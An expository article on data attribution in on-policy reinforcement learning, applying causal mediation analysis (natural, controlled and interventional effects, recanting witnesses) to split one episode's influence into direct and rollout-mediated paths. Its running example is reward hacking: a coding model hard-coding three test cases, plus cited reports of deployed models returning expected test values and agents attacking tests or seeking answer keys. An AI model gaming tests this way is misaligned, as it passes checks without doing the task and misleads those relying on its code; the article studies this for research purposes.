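# Direct and rollout-mediated effects of a single training episode in reinforcement learning

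## How one episode influences later training

Reinforcement learning trains a machine learning model on its own attempts at a task. A scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded behaviour more probable. Developers use the method on large language models for purposes that include improving their mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer.

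In on-policy reinforcement learning, the current version of the model generates the attempts it is trained on. A single attempt can influence the finished model in two ways. It helps adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The adjusted model then generates the next attempts, so the first attempt also changes the data for all later training. Separating these two influences is a problem in data attribution, the study of how individual training items affect a trained model.

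### A rewarded shortcut

Suppose a language model is learning to program and has to write a function that merges two sorted lists. There are three tests: merging [1, 2, 4] with [1, 3, 4] should give [1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4], merging two empty lists should give an empty list, and merging an empty list with [0] should give [0]. The model writes three if-statements, one for each test, and each returns the expected output. The program passes every test and earns a reward of 1, but it cannot merge any other pair of lists. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of the after-effects of training on such solutions, uses this program to illustrate hard-coded tests.

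The *policy* $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$. For a language model, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the situation is the prompt plus the text the model has written so far. An *episode* is one sampled attempt at a task together with its reward, which here means the whole three-branch program and its reward of 1. *Rollouts* are the episodes that the current policy produces in one round of training.

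The example is a case of *reward hacking*, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. Here, the proxy is passing three tests and the true aim is merging lists. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines a policy optimized for the proxy as reward hacking when it does worse on the true reward than some base policy did. Both definitions apply to whole policies, while people who study coding models usually label single programs as hacks and count them.

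That count measures a *disposition*, a tendency of the trained model, as the rate of a behaviour on tasks held out from training. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) samples one answer to each of 1,073 prompts, has a second language model judge whether the answer is a hack, and reports the share of hacks. *EvilGenie* (2025) compared language-model judges with hidden extra tests and found that the judges were highly effective on unambiguous hacks and that the extra tests added little.

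Deployed models do this too. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reports that the model sometimes returned the expected test values directly, typically after several failed attempts at a general solution. More capable systems still do it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects reports of recent agents that hard-code solutions, attack the tests or search for the answer key.

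### From reward to parameters

The simplest way to turn rewards into a parameter change is the policy gradient. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, describe its most common estimator, which leads to the update

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The update is an average over the $N$ steps in a batch of rollouts. Moving the parameters along the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ makes action $a_t$ more probable in situation $s_t$. The *advantage* $\hat A_t$ estimates how much better that action turned out than the policy's average from the same situation. The update makes the action more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The learning rate $\eta$ scales the update.

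The list-merging program has a positive advantage, so the update raises the probability of every token in it, including those in the line that compares the input with [1, 2, 4]. Because all tasks share the same parameters, the update can also make similar lines more likely in other tasks. A correct merging function would have earned the same reward, but the update strengthens whatever accompanies reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this in a small simulated policy, where traits that correlated positively with reward became more common during training and traits that correlated negatively became rarer.

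Most practical systems modify this update. Sampling is expensive, so developers would like to take several steps on the same batch, but with the plain estimator this often changes the policy destructively. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Schulman and colleagues proposed, works with a probability ratio $\rho_t$: the probability of a token under the parameters being adjusted, divided by its probability under the parameters that produced the batch. It maximizes the batch average of

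$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \hat A_t + \epsilon\,|\hat A_t|\right).$$

The second term limits how much a change in a token's probability can increase the objective, which is called clipping. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has grown by 20%. An alternative version subtracts a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones. Schulman and colleagues compared these versions on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. They measured −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty, 0.82 with clipping at 0.2, and at most 0.74 with a KL penalty. PPO usually estimates advantages using a second trained network, the value function, which predicts future reward.

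Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), dispenses with the value function. For each problem the policy samples a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and every token of answer $i$ gets the advantage

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)} .$$

GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and adds a KL penalty towards a reference model, though some later versions, such as the one in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), omit the penalty. DeepSeek's run sampled 64 answers per question and made one update per batch. The probability ratio is exactly 1 at that update, so clipping had no effect, and the result was close to the plain policy gradient with a different advantage.

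An episode's influence on training depends on the other attempts in its group. If the special-cased program is the only one of eight attempts at the merging task to pass, the mean reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the hack gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38. If four of the eight had passed, each pass would have an advantage of 1. If all eight had passed, or none, every advantage would be zero. Deleting the hack from its group would therefore remove its gradient and leave seven equal rewards, so the algorithm would learn nothing from the other attempts either.

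### When the data depend on the learner

In ordinary supervised training, developers assemble the examples in advance, so removing one changes how the model learns from the others but leaves those examples unchanged. In on-policy training, the current policy produces each round's rollouts. The algorithm uses them to compute advantages and update the parameters, which determine the policy for the next round. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a circular dependency between data and model. As Rege (2026) writes in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, a single observation "both updates the learner and shifts the distribution of future data".

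Some invented numbers illustrate the second part. Suppose the policy writes a special-casing program in 1 percent of its attempts at a problem it cannot yet solve properly, and the update from one such program raises that to 1.1 percent. With 64 attempts per group, the chance that the next group contains at least one hack rises from about 47 to about 51 percent. In a group without a hack, every attempt gets the same reward, so the group contributes nothing to the policy gradient. The first hack has therefore slightly raised the chance that a later hack will occur and be reinforced, and this can repeat in the next round.

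Reward can only strengthen behaviour that the policy already produces sometimes. This may partly explain why EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports so little success in eliciting reward hacking. EleutherAI tried many variants of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks.

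The feedback does not necessarily amplify hacking. Under GRPO, the advantage of each hack shrinks as hacks become more common in its group, from 2.65 when one rollout in eight succeeds to 1 when four do. As hacks become more frequent in later rollouts, they are therefore reinforced more often but less strongly each time. If the policy also finds the proper solution to some problems, honest programs earn reward too, which reduces the advantage of hacks in the same group. One cannot tell from the update rule which of these effects will dominate in a given run.

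### Measuring the influence of one training item

The usual standard for influence is the *leave-one-out effect*: remove an item, train again, and see how the outcome changes. Retraining once per item is far too slow for a large dataset. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, therefore adapted a tool from robust statistics. Instead of removing training item $z$, one changes its weight in the training loss by an infinitesimal amount and differentiates. For $n$ items, parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimize the average loss, and an outcome $f$, this gives

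$$f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta).$$

Here $\hat\theta_{-z}$ are the parameters after training without $z$, $L(z, \hat\theta)$ is the loss on $z$, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The inverse Hessian shrinks parameter changes that would worsen the fit to many other items. The *influence function* is a first-order approximation to the leave-one-out effect. Koh and Liang tested it on a simple classifier of handwritten digits, and its predictions for the 500 most influential items closely matched the results of actual retraining. The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex and that the parameters are at its minimum. Both assumptions are doubtful for neural networks, and an on-policy run also has no fixed dataset whose loss it could minimize.

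TracIn follows the training process instead. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, look at each step $t$ that used item $z$ and ask how much the step lowered the loss $\ell$ on a test item $z'$. To first order, the total is a sum of inner products of gradients,

$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{t \in S(z)} \eta_t\; g_t(z)^\top g_t(z'),$$

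where $S(z)$ is the set of steps that used $z$, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$, and $g_t(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on item $x$ at the parameters of that step. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on $z$ helped with $z'$. On a small digit classifier the first-order estimate for a step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change in loss. A cheaper version evaluates the gradients only at saved checkpoints, at some cost in accuracy, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out.

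The same idea carries over to the coding example if the hack rate on held-out tasks takes the place of the test loss. Call that rate $f(\theta)$. In a batch of $N$ tokens, an episode with advantage $\hat A$ changes it by roughly

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\,\hat A\; \nabla_\theta f(\theta) \cdot \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

through its share of a plain policy-gradient step. A positive value means that the step itself made the model more prone to hacking. The formula stops there, however, and leaves out everything that the changed parameters do to later steps and later rollouts.

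Garima and colleagues distinguish TracIn, which divides the change in loss over a training run among the training examples, from leave-one-out, which compares two complete training runs. The two methods can give very different results when the data contain near copies, because deleting one copy may change nothing even if the copies together had a large influence. This matters for reward hacking because a policy that has begun to special-case tests will produce many similar programs. A negligible leave-one-out effect for any one of them would not show that the group was harmless.

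Leave-one-out also becomes ambiguous when the learner collects its own data. Rege illustrates this with a two-step bandit, in which a learner chooses between options with unknown payoffs, sees a reward, updates, and chooses again. To find the effect of giving the first update less weight, one can either keep the second choice and its reward fixed and recompute the final learner, or let the altered learner make the second choice. The two procedures give the same result with a fixed dataset, but can give different results in the bandit.

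Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, describe the direct and rollout-mediated effects as an optimization path and a sampling path. They stress that the two are entangled, because changed rollouts lead to changed updates, which change later rollouts. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, they found that some training samples that looked harmful over a short horizon were beneficial over a longer one. The comparison shows that influence changes over the rounds, but it does not by itself show which path is responsible.

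The question for the special-cased program is how much of its influence on the final hack rate comes directly from its own gradient, and how much comes from the rollouts which that gradient changes. In causal inference, these are called natural direct and indirect effects, a translation of the different terms used in these two papers.

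## Direct, indirect and total effects in causal inference

Mediation analysis is the study of how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Its definitions come mostly from work on patients and treatments. The treatment variable $X$ equals 1 if a patient takes the treatment and 0 if not. It may change an intermediate variable $M$, the *mediator*, and both $X$ and $M$ may change the outcome $Y$.

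A birth-control pill may cause thrombosis (blood clots), but it also prevents pregnancy, which can itself cause thrombosis. The pill's total effect on thrombosis therefore depends on how many of its users would otherwise have become pregnant. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001, uses this example to explain that one might want the direct effect alone because it reflects a stable biological relationship and so should carry over from one population to another.

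Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that estimates of a direct effect can be biased when they come from comparing treated and untreated people with the same value of the mediator. In the pill example, this means comparing users and non-users who did not become pregnant. Women who avoid pregnancy without the pill may differ in age or health from those who avoid it with the pill, and these differences can also affect thrombosis.

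### Controlled and natural effects

Let $M(x)$ be the value the mediator would take if the treatment were set to $x$, and let $Y(x, m)$ be the outcome if the treatment were set to $x$ and the mediator to $m$. If only the treatment is set, the outcome is $Y(x) = Y(x, M(x))$. The *total effect* is the average difference $E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$, which an ordinary randomized trial measures.

The *controlled direct effect* holds the mediator at one chosen value for everybody:

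$$\text{CDE}(m) = E[Y(1, m) - Y(0, m)].$$

In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin may change how well the drug works. A doctor deciding whether to encourage aspirin would want to know the drug's controlled direct effect both with and without aspirin, and the two can differ. There is no controlled indirect effect, because fixing the mediator at any value does not remove the direct path.

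The *natural direct effect* instead leaves each patient's mediator at the value it would have had without treatment:

$$\text{NDE} = E[Y(1, M(0)) - Y(0, M(0))].$$

The expression $Y(1, M(0))$ is a *nested counterfactual* because it contains one hypothetical quantity inside another. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works only together with aspirin. This patient's natural direct effect is zero, because they would take no aspirin without treatment, but their controlled direct effect with aspirin is not zero. Pearl argues that the natural direct effect is useful in practice because it measures the benefit that would remain if the manufacturer eliminated the headache the drug causes and patients went back to their various ordinary levels of aspirin.

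For the indirect effect, Pearl reverses the construction. The patient goes without the drug but receives as much aspirin as he or she would have taken while on it, which gives $E[Y(0, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0))]$. Other authors define the natural indirect effect with the treatment switched on, as $E[Y(1, M(1)) - Y(1, M(0))]$. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) uses this second version, as does the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), which notes that the first is equally possible. Robins and Greenland's older names avoid the ambiguity. They called Pearl's version the *pure indirect effect* and the version with treatment switched on the *total indirect effect*. They called the natural direct effect the *pure direct effect*, and the direct effect measured with the mediator at its treated value the *total direct effect*.

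### Two ways to divide the total

Consider an invented drug that activates a protein, which is active in 20 percent of patients without the drug and in 80 percent with it. The chance of recovery depends on both:

| | Protein inactive | Protein active |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | 20% | 40% |
| Drug | 30% | 80% |

Assume for now that these chances are the same for all patients, whatever state their protein would have been in under the other treatment. Averaging each row over the two distributions of the protein gives four recovery rates. They are 24 percent for $Y(0, M(0))$, 40 percent for $Y(1, M(0))$, 36 percent for $Y(0, M(1))$ and 70 percent for $Y(1, M(1))$. The total effect is 70 − 24 = 46 percentage points, and there are two ways to split it:

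$$\text{TE} = \underbrace{E[Y(1,M(0)) - Y(0,M(0))]}_{\text{pure direct: } 16} + \underbrace{E[Y(1,M(1)) - Y(1,M(0))]}_{\text{total indirect: } 30}$$

$$\text{TE} = \underbrace{E[Y(1,M(1)) - Y(0,M(1))]}_{\text{total direct: } 34} + \underbrace{E[Y(0,M(1)) - Y(0,M(0))]}_{\text{pure indirect: } 12}$$

Both sums are exact, but the protein accounts for 65 percent of the effect in the first and 26 percent in the second, so which path is larger depends on which sum is used. The two pure effects, 16 and 12, do not add up to the total.

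The gap between the decompositions is the *mediated interaction*:

$$E[Y(1,M(1)) - Y(0,M(1)) - Y(1,M(0)) + Y(0,M(0))] = 70 - 36 - 40 + 24 = 18.$$

These 18 points are the part of the effect that requires both the drug and the change it makes in the protein. The first decomposition counts them as indirect and the second counts them as direct. In a linear model without interaction, this term is zero and the two decompositions agree. At the other extreme, *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example of Pearl's in which neither the drug nor the protein works without the other. Both pure effects are then zero, although the total effect is not.

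One can also report the interaction separately. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's four-way decomposition. With the inactive protein as the reference level, it divides the 46 points into a controlled direct effect of 10, a mediated interaction of 18, a pure indirect effect of 12, and a reference interaction of 6, which arises because some patients' protein is active even without the drug. In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) write that analysts often treat the mediated interaction as a nuisance, and argue that it can carry clinical information of its own. That seems right for this drug, since 18 of the 46 points belong to neither path alone.

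### An outcome from two worlds

The 40 percent figure for $Y(1, M(0))$ is the difficult one because it requires the patient to take the drug while the protein is in the state it would have had without the drug. If the drug changes a patient's protein, we can never observe both conditions together in that patient.

Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, describe an experiment that would separate direct and indirect effects. The experimenter withholds the treatment, records the mediator, returns the subject to the state before the experiment, and then gives the treatment while forcing the mediator to the recorded value. People usually can't be returned to an earlier state (the outcome may be death), but a computer program can be restored from a saved copy. A crossover trial, which observes each patient with and without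 the treatment in turn, comes close to this experiment. But Robins and Greenland showed that a crossover trial that randomizes only the treatment cannot separate the two effects without special assumptions, because it never reveals the outcome under treatment with the mediator held at its untreated value.

Researchers therefore have to infer the average of $Y(1, M(0))$ from data about other combinations. A quantity is *identifiable* if enough data of a given kind would determine its value. Pearl's condition for this is

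$$Y(1, m) \perp M(0) \quad \text{for every } m,$$

where $\perp$ means statistical independence. Knowing what a patient's protein would do without the drug must say nothing about how that patient would fare on the drug with the protein set to $m$. The condition is a *cross-world independence* assumption, because it relates a mediator from the untreated world to an outcome from the treated one. It allows the following steps:

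$$\begin{aligned} E[Y(1, M(0))] &= \sum_m E[Y(1,m) \mid M(0) = m]\; P(M(0) = m) \\ &= \sum_m E[Y(1,m)]\; P(M(0) = m). \end{aligned}$$

The first line is ordinary probability and the second uses the assumption. Each factor in the last line now belongs to a single world. A trial that randomizes both drug and protein gives the first factor, and a trial that withholds the drug and observes the protein gives the second. If treatment, mediator and outcome share no unmeasured common causes, ordinary records are enough, and the expression becomes

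$$\sum_m E[Y \mid X = 1, M = m]\; P(M = m \mid X = 0).$$

This *mediation formula* gives the 40 percent above, since 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 80 = 40. Pearl's general version requires independence only among patients who share certain measured background characteristics, which neither the treatment nor the mediator may affect.

The cross-world assumption follows from Pearl's model of causation, in which each variable is a fixed function of its direct causes and a random disturbance, and the disturbances are independent. Because the mediator and the outcome each keep the same disturbance in both worlds, independence also holds across worlds. Robins had earlier proposed a weaker model that includes only the independences within one world. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) shows the difference by listing the cross-world condition in addition to the usual requirements about confounding.

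Critics reject the extra requirement because no experiment on the treatment, mediator and outcome can test it. Robins and Richardson constructed a data-generating process for which Pearl's model correctly predicts the results of every such experiment but gives the wrong natural direct effect.

They also derived bounds on the effect under the weaker model, and the drug example shows that these can be wide. With the drug and an active protein, 20 percent of patients fail to recover. These might be exactly the 20 percent whose protein would have been active without the drug, in which case that group adds nothing to the average of $Y(1, M(0))$. The other 80 percent are counted with the protein inactive. In that condition, 30 percent of all patients recover on the drug, but the first group could account for 20 of those 30 points, leaving 10. In the most favourable case, the first group contributes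 20 points and the other patients contribute 30. The average therefore lies between 10 and 50 percent, and the pure direct effect between −14 and 26 points. Without the cross-world assumption, even perfect data would not show whether the drug's direct effect is helpful or harmful.

Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, add that background knowledge rarely helps to justify the assumption. They give a practical example where the assumption fails even though the treatment affects no common cause of the mediator and outcome, and they discuss bounds as an alternative. Naimi (2014) reviewed the dispute for epidemiologists because most of it had taken place in technical journals. The review noted that a recent introduction to mediation for epidemiologists had not mentioned the dispute.

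However, untestability alone is not enough reason to reject the natural effects. Robins and Richardson acknowledge that many effects that an experiment could measure in principle cannot be measured in practice, because the experiment would be unethical or infeasible. Any experiment also relies on the untestable assumption that its intervention changes only what it is meant to change. The natural effects differ in that no experiment could measure them even in principle, at least as long as one can manipulate only the original three variables.

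### Random draws and split treatments

One way to avoid the cross-world assumption is to use an *interventional effect*, which replaces the patient's own $M(0)$ with a random draw from the mediator's distribution among untreated patients. A trial could do this by assigning the drug and then setting each patient's protein level at random from that distribution. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) contains an early version, in which the treatment changes while the mediator is still drawn at random from its baseline distribution. In the simple three-variable case, the interventional definition leads to the same mediation formula.

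This quantity differs from the natural direct effect, though. Robins and Richardson object that the 2012 paper, which first appeared in 2006, calls it a natural direct effect, and that results about it have no bearing on the natural direct effect as Robins and Greenland defined it. An interventional indirect effect can also be positive when a treatment helps nobody, as an invented example shows. In half of all patients, a drug activates a protein that does nothing for them. In the other half, the protein would cure the disease, but the drug never activates it. The drug has no other effect, so it helps nobody. The protein is active in half of all patients with the drug and in none without it. Assigning protein activity at random from the first distribution instead of the second would cure half of the curable patients, or a quarter of all patients, so the interventional indirect effect is 25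 percentage points. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) examines which criteria a measure of an indirect effect should meet, and under which further assumptions interventional effects meet them.

Another reply is to keep the original idea but split the treatment into components. Robins and Richardson give an example in Pearl's style, in which a manufacturer plans to sell cigarettes without nicotine. A past trial recorded smoking $X$, high blood pressure $M$ and heart attacks $Y$. Suppose that nicotine affects heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the other toxins do not affect blood pressure. A smoker of the new cigarettes would then have the blood pressure of a non-smoker and the other risks of a smoker, so their outcome would be $Y(1, M(0))$.

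Let $N$ stand for exposure to nicotine and $O$ for exposure to everything else in the cigarette. In the existing data $X$, $N$ and $O$ are always equal, since people either smoke ordinary cigarettes or do not smoke. The new product would set $N = 0$ and $O = 1$, a combination that nobody in the trial experienced. Its effect is still identifiable, because blood pressure depends only on $N$, and heart attacks depend only on $O$ and blood pressure:

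$$\begin{aligned} E[Y \text{ under } N{=}0, O{=}1] &= \sum_m E[Y \mid O = 1, M = m]\; P(M = m \mid N = 0) \\ &= \sum_m E[Y \mid X = 1, M = m]\; P(M = m \mid X = 0). \end{aligned}$$

The result is again the mediation formula, but without assuming any cross-world independence. A trial can test the prediction once the new cigarettes exist. Researchers now call the effects of $N$ and $O$ *separable effects*, and also use them to study survival when patients can die of several causes.

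This approach requires an assumption about mechanisms. If the other toxins also raised blood pressure, the formula would no longer give the effect of the new cigarette. For many treatments, it is hard to name two components that act through separate pathways, and Robins and Richardson say that some of the required interventions are "quite a stretch". They regard this as a merit of the approach, since an investigator who has to describe the split will notice when it is implausible. Pearl disagreed, holding that one can speak of deactivating a causal path without adding new variables.

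### The recanting witness

Pearl also defined *path-specific effects*, which are the effects carried along a chosen set of paths through a causal diagram. Each variable receives the treated values of its causes along the chosen arrows and the untreated values along all others. The natural direct and indirect effects are special cases, and other path-specific effects can be much harder to identify. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) gives graphical conditions for when experiments can identify a path-specific effect.

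The obstacle is a variable $L$ that the treatment affects and that in turn affects both the mediator and the outcome. In the smoking example body weight could be such a variable, if smoking changes it and it influences both blood pressure and the heart. The nested counterfactual then becomes

$$Y(1, M(0)) = Y\big(1,\; L(1),\; M(0, L(0))\big).$$

The expression uses the patient's weight as a smoker for the outcome and the same patient's weight as a non-smoker for the mediator. Averaging it over patients requires the joint distribution of $L(0)$ and $L(1)$, but nobody observes both values in the same patient. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) explains that such a variable is called a *recanting witness* because it behaves as if the treatment were active along one path and "changes the story" along another.

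Experiments can leave the direct and indirect effects unknown, as a small example shows. Half of all patients have an inflammation $L$, whether or not they take a certain drug. A fever $M$ occurs exactly when there is inflammation, and a complication $Y$ occurs when both are present. The complication rate is 50 percent with or without the drug, so the total effect is zero. The drug may change nobody's inflammation, in which case the direct and indirect effects are also zero. Or it may prevent inflammation in everyone who would have had it and cause it in everyone else. Then no patient would have both inflammation with the drug and fever without it, so $Y(1, M(0))$ is always zero. The natural direct effect is −50 points and the total indirect effect is +50. Every experiment on the drug, the inflammation and the fever gives the same frequencies in both cases.

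Pearl's independent disturbances do not remove this problem, because the same disturbance governs both $L(0)$ and $L(1)$. Robins and Richardson show that further assumptions would remove it. If $L(0)$ and $L(1)$ were independent in each patient, the direct effect in the example would be −25 points. If each patient's $L(1)$ were a known function of $L(0)$, for example because treatment left the ranking of patients by weight unchanged, a different formula would apply. No data on these variables can favour one assumption over the other, and Robins and Richardson advise against adopting either just to get an answer.

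With one recanting witness $L$ and one mediator, treatment can affect the outcome by four routes: directly, through the witness alone, through the mediator alone, and through the witness and then the mediator. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) notes that, under Pearl's assumptions, data determine the effects along the direct route and the route through the mediator alone, but not how the rest divides between the two routes through the witness. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) gives the formula for the route through the mediator alone, in which the witness keeps its untreated value throughout. The conflict does not arise because the formula uses only one version of $L$.

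### Mediators that recur over time

Many treatments act through a mediator that changes repeatedly. *Multivariate Dynamic Mediation Analysis Under a Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2023) studies a 26-week trial in which an app sent encouraging prompts to first-year doctors in the United States. The mediators were physical activity, sleep and heart-rate variability, and the outcome was mood. Each day's mood and activity also influenced the next day's, so a prompt had immediate and delayed effects.

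With repeated measurements, the analyst must first decide whether the mediator is, for example, sleep on one night or the whole history of sleep. A delayed effect can also pass back and forth between mediator and outcome before the final measurement. The number of possible effect definitions grows quickly. For two mediators in sequence, *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* distinguishes eight versions of a path-specific effect, depending on whether the other routes are set to their treated or untreated values, and shows that one natural-looking set of effects does not generally add up to the total effect.

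Recanting witnesses also become common. A prompt may improve Monday's mood, which may in turn increase Tuesday's exercise, the mediator, and also directly improve Tuesday's mood. Monday's mood is then a recanting witness, even if the mediator is the complete history of activity and sleep. Luo and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging the direct effect over the distribution of mediator histories under treatment, and define the indirect effect as the rest of the total effect. They call both effects natural, but the averaging makes their direct effect interventional in the sense above.

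An investigator can instead count the witness, here Monday's mood, as part of the mediator. Defining the prompt's direct effect then no longer requires two versions of Monday's mood, but every influence that passes through that mood counts as indirect. The same choice arises when the treatment is one training episode and the mediator is the sequence of later rollouts, because the model's parameters also change between rounds.

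## One episode as treatment, later rollouts as mediator

We can apply mediation analysis to a training episode by treating the episode's weight in its own update as the treatment. Let $X = 1$ if the special-cased merging program contributes to the policy gradient normally, and $X = 0$ if the training code multiplies its contribution by zero. The mediator $M$ is all rollouts from later rounds and their rewards. The outcome $Y$ is the final model's hack rate on held-out tasks.

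The experimenter sets the weight $X$ by changing a number in the code, so no common cause of treatment and outcome can bias the comparison. Rege points out that the learner updates only after observing an episode, so the weight doesn't change the probability of any history up to and including that episode. The experimenter can therefore hold this history fixed and study the effect of one particular program, written by one particular version of the policy. The same program written 200 rounds later would be a different treatment and could have a different effect.

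The rollout-mediated path begins when the updated policy generates its first new batch. The mediator excludes the other attempts from the program's round because the policy produced them before the update. Accordingly, Liu and colleagues find no sampling effect within a round.

### Two learners and four combinations

The combination $Y(x, M(x'))$ is the outcome when the episode has weight $x$ but the later rollouts are those that would have followed from weight $x'$. To produce it, one can restore the checkpoint saved just before the update and make two copies of the learner. The first copy, the *sampler*, applies the update with weight $x'$ and then trains as usual on the rollouts it generates in each round. The second copy, the *trainee*, applies the update with weight $x$ and then trains on the sampler's rollouts in each round instead of generating its own.

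Write $U(\theta, D)$ for the parameters after training on batch $D$ from parameters $\theta$, and $U(\theta_k, D_k; x)$ for the update in round $k$ that contains the episode with weight $x$. The sampler's parameters $\varphi$ and the trainee's parameters $\vartheta$ then follow

$$\begin{aligned}
\varphi_{k+1} &= U(\theta_k, D_k; x'), & \varphi_{s+1} &= U(\varphi_s, D_s), \quad D_s \sim P(\cdot \mid \varphi_s), \\
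\vartheta_{k+1} &= U(\theta_k, D_k; x), & \vartheta_{s+1} &= U(\vartheta_s, D_s),
\end{aligned}$$

for every later round $s$. $P(\cdot \mid \varphi_s)$ is the distribution of rollouts that the sampler generates. After the last round $T$, the trainee's hack rate $f(\vartheta_{T+1})$ is $Y(x, M(x'))$.

| | Sampler kept the episode: $M(1)$ | Sampler gave it zero weight: $M(0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| **Trainee kept the episode** | $Y(1, M(1))$, the original run | $Y(1, M(0))$ |
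| **Trainee gave it zero weight** | $Y(0, M(1))$, *replay* | $Y(0, M(0))$, *recollection* |

If $x = x'$, the two copies are identical and one learner is enough. The other two cells are *crossed runs*, in which a learner trains on rollouts recorded from a different run. Replay requires only the original run's records. $Y(1, M(0))$ takes more compute because one must first train and record a run without the episode.

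The update rule determines the final model for a given set of rollouts, so the experimenter can compute $Y(1, m)$ and doesn't need the cross-world independence assumption. Some randomness remains in practice, for example in how the code shuffles a batch, but the experimenter can draw it independently of the sampling.

### What a replay measures

A developer who has stored a run's rollouts can set the program's weight to zero and train again on the same later data. Comparing the result with the original run gives the first term below, and sampling new data without the episode gives the second:

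$$\text{TE} = \underbrace{E[Y(1,M(1)) - Y(0,M(1))]}_{\text{total direct effect}} + \underbrace{E[Y(0,M(1)) - Y(0,M(0))]}_{\text{pure indirect effect}}.$$

The recorded training run is the treated run, so its rollouts are $M(1)$ and replay measures the *total* direct effect, not Pearl's natural (pure) direct effect.

These names depend on how one codes the treatment. If removing the episode is the treatment, the original run is the untreated state and replay measures the natural direct effect of removal. Only the sign of the numbers changes. Because the names can change, a report of a "direct effect" should state whose rollouts the two learners share.

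Rege defines replay and recollection for any change in weight. For complete removal, Rege's replay effect, averaged over the futures the original learner might have sampled, is the total direct effect, and the recollection effect minus the replay effect is the pure indirect effect, both with the sign reversed. Liu and colleagues' RL-LOO compares the final model without a sample to the original one and includes changes in later sampling, so it corresponds to the total effect, again with the sign reversed. These correspondences are a translation, since neither paper uses the terms natural direct or indirect effect. Rege instead draws on the causal literature about interventions that change over time.

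The closest published use of natural effects appears to be Mahale's *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), which studies AI agents that are not being trained. Mahale analyses a sequence of model and tool calls that ends in a decision. Mahale resamples one step, fixes the later steps at their recorded actions, and calls the resulting change the step's natural direct effect. The rest of the total effect is the mediated effect. Replay has the same structure, with later rollouts in place of later actions.

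*Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) is closer to training, because it studies models that keep updating their weights on text they have just generated. In one condition, a frozen model generates all the text for a separate learner. In another, a new model processes saved, degraded text with and without updates. In the third, the current model generates text, learns from it and generates again. Comparing these conditions shows where the damage arises, but the paper explicitly does not divide the loss into additive shares. The comparisons also cover a whole stream of text, whereas the combinations above isolate a single episode.

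### What the direct path contains

The direct effect includes both the episode's own update and how that update changes the learner's response to later data. Suppose two learners differ only in whether they trained on the hack, and both then train on the same recorded batch of programs and rewards. Each learner computes the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ at its own parameters, so the same honest solution can change the two learners by different amounts. The gap between their hack rates may grow or shrink in every later round, even though they always train on the same data.

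The total direct effect is thus the sum of the immediate change and all later changes in the gap:

$$f(\theta_{k+1}(1)) - f(\theta_{k+1}(0)) \;+\; \text{changes while both learners train on } M(1).$$

Here $\theta_{k+1}(x)$ are the parameters just after the update with weight $x$. Liu and colleagues' optimization path also includes both parts, so "direct" does not mean "immediate".

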